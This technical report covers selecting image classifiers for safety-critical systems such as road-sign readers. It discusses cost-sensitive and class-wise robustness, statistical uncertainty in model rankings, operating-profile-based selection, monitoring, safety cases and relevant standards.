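Zhang and Evans apply the same idea to robustness. In the simplest version, the matrix contains only ones and zeros. An image is cost-sensitively robust up to ε if no allowed change can give it a label that the matrix marks as harmful. The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images not proven robust in this sense, counting only images from classes with at least one harmful wrong label.

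When some mistakes cost more than others, they define a robust cost, which adds up the costs of all the wrong labels that the proof method cannot rule out for each image, then averages these totals over the images. This overstates the possible damage, because the model can give an image only one label at a time. Under the matrix above, a 30 km/h sign that could become either 100 or 120 would contribute 180, although the worse of the two labels costs 100.

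They also train networks for this measure by adding a penalty for every harmful label that the method cannot rule out. The table compares the cost-sensitive robust error of these networks with that of networks trained to treat all errors alike, for pixel changes of up to 0.2 on digits and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Error to prevent | Equal treatment | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
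| 2 read as anything else | 14.34% | 3.68% |
| Any odd digit misread | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| Frog labelled as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Dog labelled as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |

In these five cases, the error on clean images also fell slightly. The benefit is largest when few errors matter. Training that gave equal protection to half of all digit pairs cut the robust error by less than a third. Unequal costs leave more room for improvement. In a test based on cheque forgery, only changes from a smaller digit to a larger one carried a cost, equal to the square of the difference. Training reduced the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947. A cost matrix for speed limits would look similar, with the highest costs for the largest overestimates.

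Part of the gain in these figures may come from networks that are easier to verify, as happened with DiffAI, because the proof method uses a loose bound and never splits the problem into cases. The CIFAR-10 networks also mislabelled more than a quarter of clean images, which would rule them out for most safety-critical uses.

Xin and colleagues adapted the approach for use with smoothing, which works for larger networks. Their certificate replaces p_B, the highest probability of any wrong label, with the highest probability of a harmful one. In the earlier example, p_B was 0.1 and the certified distance was 0.32. If the most likely harmful label has a probability of 0.001, the distance rises to 0.55.

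For skin lesions, the training method weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The resulting classifier recognised 41.3% of malignant lesions, against 25.0% for the best method that weighted all errors equally. This is a large improvement, but the classifier still misses more than half of the malignant lesions.

### Class gaps after adversarial training

Adversarial training raises average robustness to pixel changes, but some classes gain far less than others. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) traces this finding to Benz and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that robust accuracy could differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes. That year, Xu and colleagues named the problem "robust fairness" and proposed a first remedy, giving weak classes more weight in training.

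The gaps remain large in newer work. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, the network labelled 47.4% of all images correctly at a pixel change of 8/255, but only 12.9% of those in its weakest class. Without an attack, it labelled 82.7% of all images correctly and 55.8% of those in its weakest class. The gap without an attack is more relevant to an operator worried mainly about weather.

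Some of the widening of the gap between classes under attack is arithmetic. Zhang and Evans could not prove robustness for any pair of digits in a network without robust training. That network scores zero for every class, so it has no gap between them. A gap can appear once training raises the average score.

Shah and colleagues compared 17 robustly trained CIFAR-10 models. Their score for an image is about 1.25 times the difference between the probability that the model gives to the correct class and the highest probability it gives to a wrong one, or zero if the label is wrong. They average this over each class and report that more robust models have larger gaps. Three of the models show why that needs careful reading:

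| Model | Correct under attack | Average score | Weakest class | Strongest class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 78.8% | 0.526 | 0.335 | 0.654 | 0.319 |
| Augustin2020 | 72.9% | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.652 | 0.435 |
| Wu2020 | 73.7% | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.158 | 0.111 |

Wu2020 has the smallest gap of all 17 models, but its strongest class scores lower than the weakest class of either of the other two. A small gap is therefore a poor reason to choose a model. Relative to the average score, the gap is instead mostly smaller in the high-scoring models.

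The scores are also a weak basis for comparing models. Wu2020 withstands attacks slightly more often than Augustin2020, but its average score is less than a quarter as high. The score depends on how confident a model is, and multiplying all of a model's outputs by a constant changes its confidence without changing its labels. Shah and colleagues describe the scores as certified distances, but it seems safer to use them only to compare classes within one model.

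Cat is the weakest class in 13 of the 17 models compared, and dog is the weakest in the other four. Shah and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the data, in which cats and dogs look alike, rather than from a particular training method. If so, switching to another robustly trained model is unlikely to remove it.

### Remedies for weak classes

Jin and colleagues compared several remedies by training the same ResNet-18 design from scratch with each. CFA adjusts the training attacks for each class, WAT trains for the worst class, and FAAL gives more weight to classes that do badly. TRADES, another common form of adversarial training, was not designed to help weak classes.

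| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean average | Clean weakest class | Attacked average | Attacked weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.7% | 55.8% | 47.4% | 12.9% |
| TRADES | 82.5% | 66.1% | 49.1% | 20.7% |
| CFA with TRADES | 80.4% | 66.2% | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| WAT with TRADES | 80.4% | 66.0% | 46.2% | 30.7% |
| FAAL with TRADES | 81.6% | 68.9% | 48.5% | 33.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | 82.9% | 69.7% | 49.7% | 34.9% |

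The best remedies raise accuracy on the weakest class by about 13 to 14 points over TRADES, with almost no loss in average accuracy. Jin and colleagues' method beats FAAL by only 1.3 points, or 13 images in a class of 1,000, so we can't tell from the table which of the two is better.

Their explanation for the limits of reweighting is more useful to an engineer than their small lead. The weakest class on the training images may not be the weakest on the test images, so reweighting can concentrate training on the wrong class. FAAL and Xu and colleagues' method made this mismatch worse. Their own method avoids choosing a class to favour. It penalises the spectral norm of the confusion matrix, which records how often attacked images of each class receive each wrong label. The spectral norm is a single number that limits how large the error of any one class can be.

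Other methods from the same period still adjust the classes directly. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes DAFA, an earlier method that trades robustness between similar classes and might suit the cat and dog classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) optimises the class weights together with the network. It also reports that the robust accuracies of the classes tend to fall into two groups, for reasons still unknown.

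The remedies help very little when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, models trained with PGD or TRADES correctly classified 1% of the weakest class's images under attack, and no remedy raised this above 4%. Errors on the weakest class are also not necessarily the most dangerous, so a method that helps this class may be correcting a harmless confusion. Jin and colleagues tested only pixel attacks, so an engineer who wants a model to recognize 30 km/h signs more reliably in fog would have to repeat DeepCert's class-by-class haze tests before and after retraining.

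## How far a ranking of models can be trusted

A lead as small as that of Jin and colleagues' method may be due to chance. The test images may happen to suit one model, one model may have had a lucky training run, or the winner may lead only because someone compared many candidates. Testing more images reduces the first problem, but it does not show how the model would perform if the manufacturer retrained it.

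### Sampling error

If a verifier proves robustness for 54 of 100 randomly chosen images, the verified robust accuracy on those images is exactly 54%. As an estimate for all images of the same kind, it has a 95% interval of roughly

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed share and n the number of images. The square root is 0.050 here, so the interval is 54% ± 10 points, or about 44% to 64%. For a class of 450 images, such as the 120 km/h signs, an accuracy of 95% has a margin of about ±2 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Near 50%, a margin of one point takes about 9,600.

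The formula doesn't work when every result is the same. For each small speed-sign network, DeepCert's proof and test agreed on the haze threshold for all 30 images, so the formula would give a margin of zero. The zero-failure bound from the section on failure rates works better here. Solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 9.5%, so the two methods could still disagree on almost one image in ten.

Verification is slow, so researchers often verify only part of a test set. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, replaced some of a network's ReLU units with linear functions, which are easier to verify. They normally used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but for one network they checked all 10,000. Its verified accuracy was 52% on the 1,000 images and 51.44% on the full set.

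Han and Kim conclude that 1,000 images are enough to measure the performance of their methods. That many images are enough to estimate one network's accuracy to within about three percentage points, but not to decide their closest comparison, in which two ways of choosing the units to replace scored 52.0% and 51.7%, a difference of three images.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 54 of 100 images with model A and 46 of 100 with model B. If the models were tested on different sets of images, the 8-point difference would have a margin of error of ±14 points, so B could easily be the better model.

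When both models are tested on the same images, the engineer can compare them image by image. Images that both models pass or both fail do not help to decide between them, so only the others count:

| | B proved | B not proved |
|---|---|---|
| A proved | 45 | 9 |
| A not proved | 1 | 45 |

The models differ on ten images, and nine of these favour A. If neither model were better, each of the ten would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. A split of 9 to 1 or more in either direction would then have a probability of 22/1,024, or about 2%. With b = 9 and c = 1, the standard error of the difference is

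√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n = √(10 − 0.64) ÷ 100 = 0.031,

which gives a difference of 8 ± 6 points.

The same totals could also arise if A did better on 30 images and B did better on 22. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. With only the two percentages, an engineer cannot distinguish these cases, so they need to ask for the result on each image.

The evidence for ranking one of Han and Kim's two variants above the other is weak. In the best case for the leader, the variants differ only on the three images that make up its lead. Even then, if the two were equally good, one or the other would come out ahead on all three by chance a quarter of the time.

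Pairing narrows the interval most when the same images are difficult for both models. The difficult images often differed between the digit networks described earlier, so a paired comparison of similar models would still need many images.

### Training the same model again

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the images in random order, often with random shifts or flips. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks.

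In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and some networks exceeded 95%. To check whether those networks were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second.

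Jordan also derived a way to separate real differences between networks from the luck of the test set. For a large test set, it is approximately

real variance = observed variance − (1/n²)·(sum over all images of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)),

where eᵢ is the share of runs that mislabel image i. The subtracted part is the variance that would appear if each network's errors on different images were independent. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed standard deviation was 0.149. That leaves only about 0.03 points for real differences between seeds, so retraining many times to find a higher clean accuracy would have achieved almost nothing.

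This result does not hold under changed conditions. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks, Jordan estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. Simulated corruptions can produce much larger differences. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their seed, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, that differed only in the last stage of training. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between copies, with corruptions at their highest severity.

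| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet (real photographs) | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The test set has 50,000 images, so sampling error accounts for only about 0.2 of the 2.4 points for pixelation. The rest reflects real differences between networks. Two ResNet-50 networks trained the same way could easily differ by six points on pixelated images. If two designs differ by less than that and each was trained only once, the comparison does not show which design is better.

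Clean accuracy was little help in finding the seeds that were most accurate under corruption. The 95% intervals for the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under each corruption all included zero, as did the intervals for the correlations between accuracies under different corruptions. With 50 networks, the analysis could have missed a weak correlation. Even so, an engineer who wants the seed that is most accurate on blurred images will have to test the networks on blurred images.

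*Suppress and Diversify*, a newer paper, shows a similar pattern in its results for eight seeds of a method for making networks more robust. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. The paper describes the variance as minimal, but the baseline scored 32.9% on ImageNet-C, so the gain was 1.3 points for the worst seed and 4.7 for the best. All eight seeds beat the baseline, so the method probably helps, but the size of the benefit is much less certain, particularly because the table gives only one result for the baseline.

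A few extra seeds may not settle a close comparison. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) trained variants of its method with three seeds each and compared them seed by seed. The best variant led another by 0.10 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. The interval is wide partly because, with only three seeds, the standard error is multiplied by 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. The paper rightly says its results do not show that the variants perform equally well.

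### Seeds and verified robustness

In an experiment published in 2026, researchers examined how seeds affect proofs. They trained ten networks on MNIST digits and ten on Mars Frost, a collection of orbital photographs for detecting frost. The networks in each group differed only in their seed. The researchers then ran a verifier on 100 images per network.

Across the ten MNIST networks, the standard deviation was 0.057 points for clean accuracy and 28.9 points for verified robust accuracy, about 500 times as large. Sampling error cannot explain the spread in robust accuracy, because if all ten networks were equally robust, their scores on 100 images would have a standard deviation of at most about five points.

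On Mars Frost, the standard deviation of verified accuracy was 11.8 points. The researchers compared this figure and the one for MNIST with the improvements claimed in recent papers on verified robustness, the largest of which was 9.85 points. The MNIST figure was clearly larger, but the Mars Frost figure was not significantly larger. They concluded that many published improvements are unconvincing.

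The experiment is a good reason to train each model with more than one seed, but it is weak evidence against improvements measured on other networks because it used one small architecture. The standard deviation is also uncertain because it comes from only ten networks. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation on MNIST runs from about 20 to 53 points.

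The spread between seeds also depends on the perturbation level, and is largest where robust accuracy falls steeply as ε grows. Suppose one network's verified accuracy falls evenly from 90% at ε = 0.006 to 10% at ε = 0.010. Another seed might produce the same curve shifted to the right by 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step. At ε = 0.008, the two networks would score 50% and 70%, although the difference in the changes they tolerate would hardly matter to a buyer. The experiment used levels of 0.006 to 0.008 for MNIST and 0.0003 to 0.0009 for Mars Frost, the latter all less than a quarter of a brightness step.

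Networks trained for provable robustness seem to vary much less. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) repeated one of its CIFAR-10 experiments with a method called CC-IBP. At a pixel change of 8/255, verified accuracy averaged 35.06%, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. The paper's three methods scored 35.44%, 35.27% and 35.04%, so even this small variation makes their order uncertain.

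Results for smoothed classifiers are also fairly stable. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports standard deviations across five seeds that are below 0.5% of the average certified distance on MNIST and between about 0.5% and 4% on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because an average distance does not depend on the slope of the curve at one chosen level.

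None of the papers in the 2026 survey reported how much their results varied, but some other papers do. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), for example, gives means and standard deviations over three to five runs. Such figures are more useful to a buyer than a general estimate of seed variance, because the variance evidently depends on the training method, the data and the level tested.

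### Is it sound to pick the most robust seed?

According to the paper on the 2026 experiment, it is unsound to verify networks trained from several seeds and keep the best, and the chosen network may not be better on other images.

A certificate applies to one trained network, so choosing a network after verification does not weaken any of its proofs. If a verifier has proved that a network labels an image correctly under every allowed change, the proof is equally valid whether the engineer chose that network at random or because it scored best out of ten.

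That reply is correct, but it covers only the images the verifier checked. The buyer also wants to know how the network will do on new images, and the winner's score is biased upwards as an estimate of that. Suppose ten networks each have a true verified accuracy of 50%, and their scores on 100 images vary independently. The highest score will average about 58%, although the network that achieved it is no better than the others.

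Whether the top-ranked network is better depends on how much of its lead carries over to other images. The researchers measured this by correlating the networks' verified accuracies on two test sets. The lowest correlation at any level was 96.6% for MNIST and 31.1% for Mars Frost. At these correlations, if scores vary equally on both sets, a network that scores 10 points above average on one should score about 9.7 points above average on the other for MNIST, but only about 3.1 for Mars Frost.

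The MNIST result contradicts a general rule against picking the best seed, because some of those networks were more robust than others and choosing one of the more robust ones was sensible. For Mars Frost, the evidence is less clear than the researchers suggest. With ten networks, a correlation of 31.1% has a 95% interval from about −40% to 79%, and the correlations at the other five levels were between 41.6% and 83.4%. Picking the best seed might help on Mars Frost too, though probably by less than its score implies.

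Jordan reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy. If all runs are equally good on new data, one run is enough, but if they differ, it is better to train several and keep the best. Jordan found such differences when retraining BERT-Large, a language model. The estimated real standard deviation between its runs was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for a smaller version.

The objection to picking the best seed is much stronger when someone is comparing training methods. A method given ten attempts has an advantage over one given a single attempt, so the fair comparison is between averages over several seeds. The average is also the better guide if the manufacturer plans to retrain the network after the purchase, because the old network's proofs and the benefit of its lucky seed will not carry over to the new one.

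### Fresh test sets

An engineer can check whether a winner is really better by testing it on fresh images that were not used to train or choose the model. In the example of ten equal networks, the winner's expected score falls from 58% to 50%. If the winner's lead was real, most of it remains. The score on the fresh images is also an unbiased estimate of performance on further images of the same kind.

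Only the top-ranked models need this test, which limits the amount of verification required. An engineer could compare ten models on 100 images each, then run the best two on 1,000 fresh images and compare their results image by image. The fresh images must come from the conditions in which the system will operate, because more clear-weather photographs would not show whether a model's lead holds in fog.

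Selection bias can also enter before models are compared, when researchers tune their training settings. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reported MNIST results of 74% and 86.8% for one training method on two network designs. When the researchers later repeated the training with ten seeds, both published results were the best of the ten. They had expected this because they had tuned the settings on the seed used for those results. If that seed had no advantage, it would come first for both designs about one time in 100.

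Tuning on the test images themselves is another source of bias, and *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* reports that it is common in this field. The effect can be small. For CC-IBP at a pixel change of 2/255, the value of the main setting selected in a separate validation study was the same as in the paper's original tuning. Retraining with that value gave a verified accuracy of 63.70%, compared with 63.78% before.

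Unequal tuning effort had a much larger effect. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, an older method called SABR had a published verified accuracy of 20.46%, almost six points behind CC-IBP's 26.39%. After SABR was retuned in the same paper, its accuracy rose to 25.85%. Nine-tenths of CC-IBP's apparent advantage therefore came from tuning. A fresh test set would not have revealed this, because the badly tuned SABR network really was worse. To compare methods fairly, an engineer has to tune each one to a similar extent.

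More recent work still reports its final figures on standard datasets. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* certifies its networks on the validation sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which it describes as common practice. Published scores on these datasets are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but researchers have used the same images for years to decide which methods to keep, which is not true of a buyer's own photographs.

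If the chosen model does badly on the fresh images and the engineer tries another model on the same images, they become part of the selection process. After several rounds, the best score on them will again be too high, so the engineer should keep a further set in reserve or decide in advance how many models to test on the fresh images.

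## Choosing a classifier for stated operating conditions

Fresh test images can confirm a model's lead only in the conditions they show. An engineer therefore has to state the operating conditions before comparing any models, and can then proceed in six steps:

1. List the conditions in which the system will work and the share of inputs expected in each (the operational profile).
2. Set a minimum accuracy for every class in every condition.
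3. Discard each model that misses a minimum.
4. Rank the remaining models by expected cost per input, using a cost matrix.
5. Send the critical cases for the leading one or two models to a formal verifier.
6. Confirm the winner on fresh images from the listed conditions.

Published methods support most of the individual steps. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) tell developers to describe the operating environment, derive performance and robustness requirements from it, check every candidate model against them and verify the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen. In one of their examples, five models exceed the minimum accuracy for all ten classes, but each model is best at a different class. Choosing among them means trading accuracy on some classes for accuracy on others, and the best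 choice may differ between rural and urban roads.

Hawkins and colleagues do not say how to make that trade-off, so Step 4 combines the cost matrices of Zhang and Evans with the weighted failure rates of Zhao and colleagues. Paterson and colleagues support comparing models at each level of haze or blur, but two of them also worked on AMLAS, so their paper is not independent of it. The order of the steps and the use of proofs only for critical cases are this report's synthesis. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence against a simpler rule, such as choosing the model with the best average accuracy.

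### Setting the minimums

Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for an acceptable level of risk: an existing system, an applicable standard, and the views of experts and users. As an example of comparison with an existing system, they use a model that refers patients with eye disease. It labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one human specialist made that error 20 times. An engineer could similarly compare a model that reads road signs with drivers who look at the same hazy pictures.

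The rest of the system can lower the accuracy required on each image. Another of their examples is a pedestrian detector with a required accuracy of 80%, in a vehicle that acts on the majority result over several frames. If errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But the same fog affects all five frames, so their errors are not independent. The engineer should therefore measure accuracy after voting, on real sequences of frames.

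Each minimum also needs enough test images. Seven speed limits in three haze conditions give 21 minimums. If a model labels 70 of 100 images correctly for one minimum, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%, so the test does not show that the model meets a minimum of 65%. Accuracy of 70% on about 320 images would. For a safety-critical system, it seems right to require the lower end of the interval to be above the minimum, because otherwise a small test set makes passing easier.

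This strict rule will discard some good models. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 21 independent checks will pass all of them only 34% of the time. Setting minimums only where a failure would matter helps, as does deciding before testing how many more images to try if a model narrowly fails.

The critical cases for step 5 should include images for which a wrong label could cause serious harm and the tested threshold is only slightly above the densest haze expected. The engineer should add a random sample of other images, because an image with a high threshold can also have a hidden failure. A counterexample within the expected range is a reason to reject the model or restrict its use. A time-out is inconclusive, so the engineer has to rely on closely spaced tests for those images.

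### Two models at two sites

In the following invented example, all errors cost the same, so ranking by expected cost is the same as ranking by overall accuracy.

| | Clear air | Light haze | Heavy haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of model B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Share of inputs, inland road | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Share of inputs, harbour road | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

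On the inland road, A's overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.968 and B's is 0.954, so A is the better choice. On the harbour road, the same models have accuracies of 0.860 for A and 0.896 for B, so B is the better choice.

The engineer does not need exact frequencies to reach these answers. A gains 0.02 on B in clear air, loses 0.02 in light haze and loses 0.20 in heavy haze, so A is better whenever

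share of clear air > share of light haze + 10 × share of heavy haze.

If light haze stays at 9% of inputs on the inland road, classifier A remains the better choice until heavy haze reaches about 7.5%, more than seven times the estimate. Better weather records for that road would therefore not be worth paying for.

Differences in how serious the errors are could change the decision more easily. If an error in heavy haze is more than about eight times as serious as any other error, B becomes the better choice inland too.

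A minimum can also overrule the average. With a required accuracy of 0.65 in heavy haze, step 3 discards A at both sites, including the one where it makes fewer errors overall. This is the purpose of a minimum, but the engineer has another option, which is to design the system so that it does not rely on the classifier in heavy haze at all. On the remaining inputs, A scores 0.973 inland and B scores 0.956. On the harbour road, A now leads as well, by 0.950 to 0.945. The engineer should therefore decide what the system will do in heavy haze before choosing the model. (On the harbour road, it would have to manage without the classifier for a fifth of all inputs.)

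The engineer can also use the profile to decide how many images to test in each condition. Suppose each model is tested on separate images, with 1,000 in clear air, 1,000 in light haze and 100 in heavy haze. B's lead of 3.6 points on the harbour road then has a 95% margin of error of ±2.9 points, and the small heavy-haze sample accounts for 86% of the variance. Testing 700 images in each condition, for the same total, reduces the margin to ±1.6 points. Testing both models on the same images would usually reduce it further.

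### Switching models as haze thickens

Paterson and colleagues suggest that a system with a haze sensor could switch models as the haze thickens, because the models' accuracy curves cross for both speed signs and CIFAR-10. They did not build or test such a system.

On the harbour road, using A in clear air and B in haze would give an accuracy of 0.906, one point better than B alone. If the sensor always chose the wrong model, the accuracy would be 0.850. With a share q of wrong choices, equal in all three conditions, the accuracy is

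0.906 − 0.056·q,

which falls to B's 0.896 when q is about 18%.

Missing heavy haze does much more harm than reporting haze in clear air. False reports of haze can at worst cancel the gain, because the system then uses B all the time. If the sensor misses a quarter of the heavy haze, the gain is gone even if the sensor makes no other mistake. An engineer should therefore set the sensor to report haze when the reading is uncertain. The calculation also assumes that the sensor's mistakes are unrelated to the classifiers' mistakes. A sensor that estimates haze from the same camera image may well fail on the pictures that the classifiers are most likely to get wrong.

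The haze level depends on distance as well as visibility, so one visibility reading for the whole scene may not be enough. When visibility is 200 m, a speed-sign system would need model 3A for a sign 20 m away and model 3B for a sign 100 m away in the same picture. It would have to estimate each sign's distance as well as the visibility.

If the haze level fluctuates around the switching point, the system may also switch repeatedly between models that give different labels. Engineers usually address this with two switching points, for example moving to B above 0.5 and returning to A only below 0.4. Using the less accurate model this close to the crossing point lowers accuracy only slightly, because the two models perform about equally there.

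Switching between models has one advantage for formal verification. Suppose the system switches at a sensor reading of 0.45 and the reading is never off by more than 0.05. Model A then needs a proof only for haze from 0 to 0.5, and model B only for haze from 0.4 upwards. This requires a small change to the range in the haze query. Together, the two proofs can cover the full range for an image that neither model could handle over that range alone. This coverage depends on the sensor error staying within 0.05.

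To gain one point, the operator has to test, verify, store and update two models, and each must be acceptable in every condition where the sensor might select it by mistake. On the inland road, perfect switching would add only 0.4 points to A's accuracy. A single model with a fallback for heavy haze is probably the better design unless the curves cross much more steeply than in this example.

### Monitoring, fallback and drift

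A system with a fallback needs to detect when to use it. Hawkins and colleagues require the system to monitor the model's outputs, its internal states and the assumptions behind its development. In their example, a car with a pedestrian detector meant for daylight measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Other monitors compare incoming images statistically with the training data, or use the model's confidence.

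If the driver needs ten seconds to take over at 90 km/h, the car travels 250 m before anyone is in control, which may be farther than the driver can see in fog. The handover therefore has to begin while the fog is still thin, or the car has to slow down by itself first.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of heavy haze and raises a false alarm on 2% of other inputs. On the harbour road, 92% of its alarms are correct. On the inland road, where heavy haze makes up 1% of inputs, only 32% are correct. Drivers who see two false alarms for every real one may stop taking alarms seriously, so a monitor that is adequate on the harbour road can be useless on the inland road.

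Conditions can drift after deployment. If only their frequencies change, for instance because a new power station brings more haze, the measured accuracies still hold and the engineer can put the new shares into the same sum. The engineer can get those shares from the haze sensor's log, without any labelled images. On the inland road, each percentage point of inputs that moves from clear air to heavy haze lowers A's accuracy by about 0.48 points and B's by about 0.26.

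A scratched lens, a replacement camera or a new design of sign is a harder problem because it changes the pictures themselves, so the old accuracies no longer apply. Detecting a drop in accuracy requires labelled images. An operator could label 200 clear-air images a week. At its expected accuracy of 0.98, A will misclassify about four of them. Investigating whenever A misclassifies nine or more would give roughly one false alarm a year, and a fall to 0.95 would trigger an investigation in about two weeks out of three. Detecting a similar fall in heavy haze would take far longer on the inland road, where few such images arrive.

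Moving a system to a new site is a sudden form of drift. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes in its March 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* that a function approved for one airport may need approval for another. Anyone who wants to reuse a trained model has to check whether the old and new operating conditions match. If the operator retrains the model, AMLAS requires the deployment checks to be repeated for the updated version.

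### How the evidence enters a safety case

Developers of safety-critical systems often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. It starts with a broad claim and breaks it down into narrower ones until each rests directly on evidence. For a sign reader, some of the lowest claims might be these:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains to be justified |
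|---|---|---|
| The model reads at least 95% of 30 km/h signs in light haze | Simulation tests | Simulated haze affects the model as real haze does |
| Simulated haze is a fair substitute for real haze | Photographs taken in fog | The photographs represent the site |
| In 300 listed images, no uniform haze up to 0.5 turns a 30 into a higher limit | Formal proofs | Other images behave similarly, and the verifier is correct |
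| The model misreads fewer than one sign in 10,000 | Random samples weighted by the operational profile | The frequencies are right and the samples independent |

*The missing link* (2021), which sets out a template for arguments about perception in automated driving, recommends that the upper steps of a safety case be deductive, so that the narrower claims logically imply the broader ones. Only the lowest claims should rely on generalising from test results. Even with a formal proof, drawing a conclusion about the next sign on the road from the 300 images means generalising in this way.

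Hawkins and colleagues are particularly sceptical of proofs about pixel changes. They remark that a network's tolerance of changes below 0.06 in one image is little guide to how it will cope with rain. The developer has to justify the claim that a formal property adequately represents the safety requirement. For the haze proof in the table, this means relating 0.5 to a visibility and explaining why uniform haze is an acceptable model. As an example of contextual testing, Hawkins and colleagues suggest measuring how much blur a network tolerates and relating that amount to material on the lens.

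At least one complete safety case for a learned vision component is public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the AMLAS process to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a neural network. Both the software and the safety case are open source. The researchers chose a minimal set of operating conditions, but the argument was still large, and AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence. They did not consider deliberate attacks, because ISO 21448, a related standard for road vehicles, excludes them.

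Borg and colleagues relied on tests for SMIRK because they consider testing substantially more mature than formal verification for networks of this kind. They tested the network on separate images and the complete braking system in a simulator, since testing the network alone would miss many safety violations. A monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data. They claim that the evidence is sufficient for the learned component. However, SMIRK runs only in simulation, so the case is a useful template but does not show that such evidence would satisfy a regulator for a car on a public road. It also does not show how an assessor would weigh a robustness proof.

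One of the team's lessons applies to step 4. Everyone on the project had to agree on the formula for selecting a model, because it contained the essential trade-offs. This is a good reason to settle the costs and minimums before anyone sees the models' scores. The team also learned that artificial images limited the validity of the negative examples, those without a pedestrian. A sign reader trained on simulated scenes could have a similar weakness with objects that only resemble signs.

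Paul, Prince and colleagues developed a different assurance approach for the US Federal Aviation Administration, built around an example system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. There is still no settled way to judge when a safety case has enough evidence on a particular concern, and Borg and colleagues cite earlier work on automotive perception that describes this as an open question.

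### What standards and the law require

Besides AMLAS and EASA's guidance, an engineer in Europe is likely to come across the following documents. EASA's April 2023 report *IPC Project ForMuLA*, written with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, covers formal methods. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems.

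| Document | Proof, testing or neither | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | At least one of the two for each safety requirement | No |
| EASA guidance, Issue 02 | Testing for robustness; formal methods expected for one other task | No |
| ForMuLA report | Neither; explores uses of proof | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Neither; Part 2 explains how to use formal methods | Not by itself |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Verification and a safety argument, but no compulsory proof | Not by itself |
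| AI Act, Article 15 | Neither; requires an appropriate level of robustness | Yes, from the dates below |

None of the six makes a formal proof of robustness to haze or pixel changes compulsory.

The requirements in AMLAS bind only developers who claim to follow it. AMLAS requires a log of the measures that kept the verification data from the development team, and the more critical the model is, the more independent its verification should be. Results must also cover relevant combinations of conditions, which neither DeepCert nor ImageNet-C tests.

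EASA sets objectives for stability under fluctuating inputs, such as sensor noise, and for robustness in adverse conditions, with test cases that include fog and snow. Both match the evidence discussed here. Separately, a developer who converts or optimises a trained network to run on the aircraft's computer must verify that the network has kept its properties, and EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal ones. Without this check, a proof about the original network might not apply to the version used in flight.

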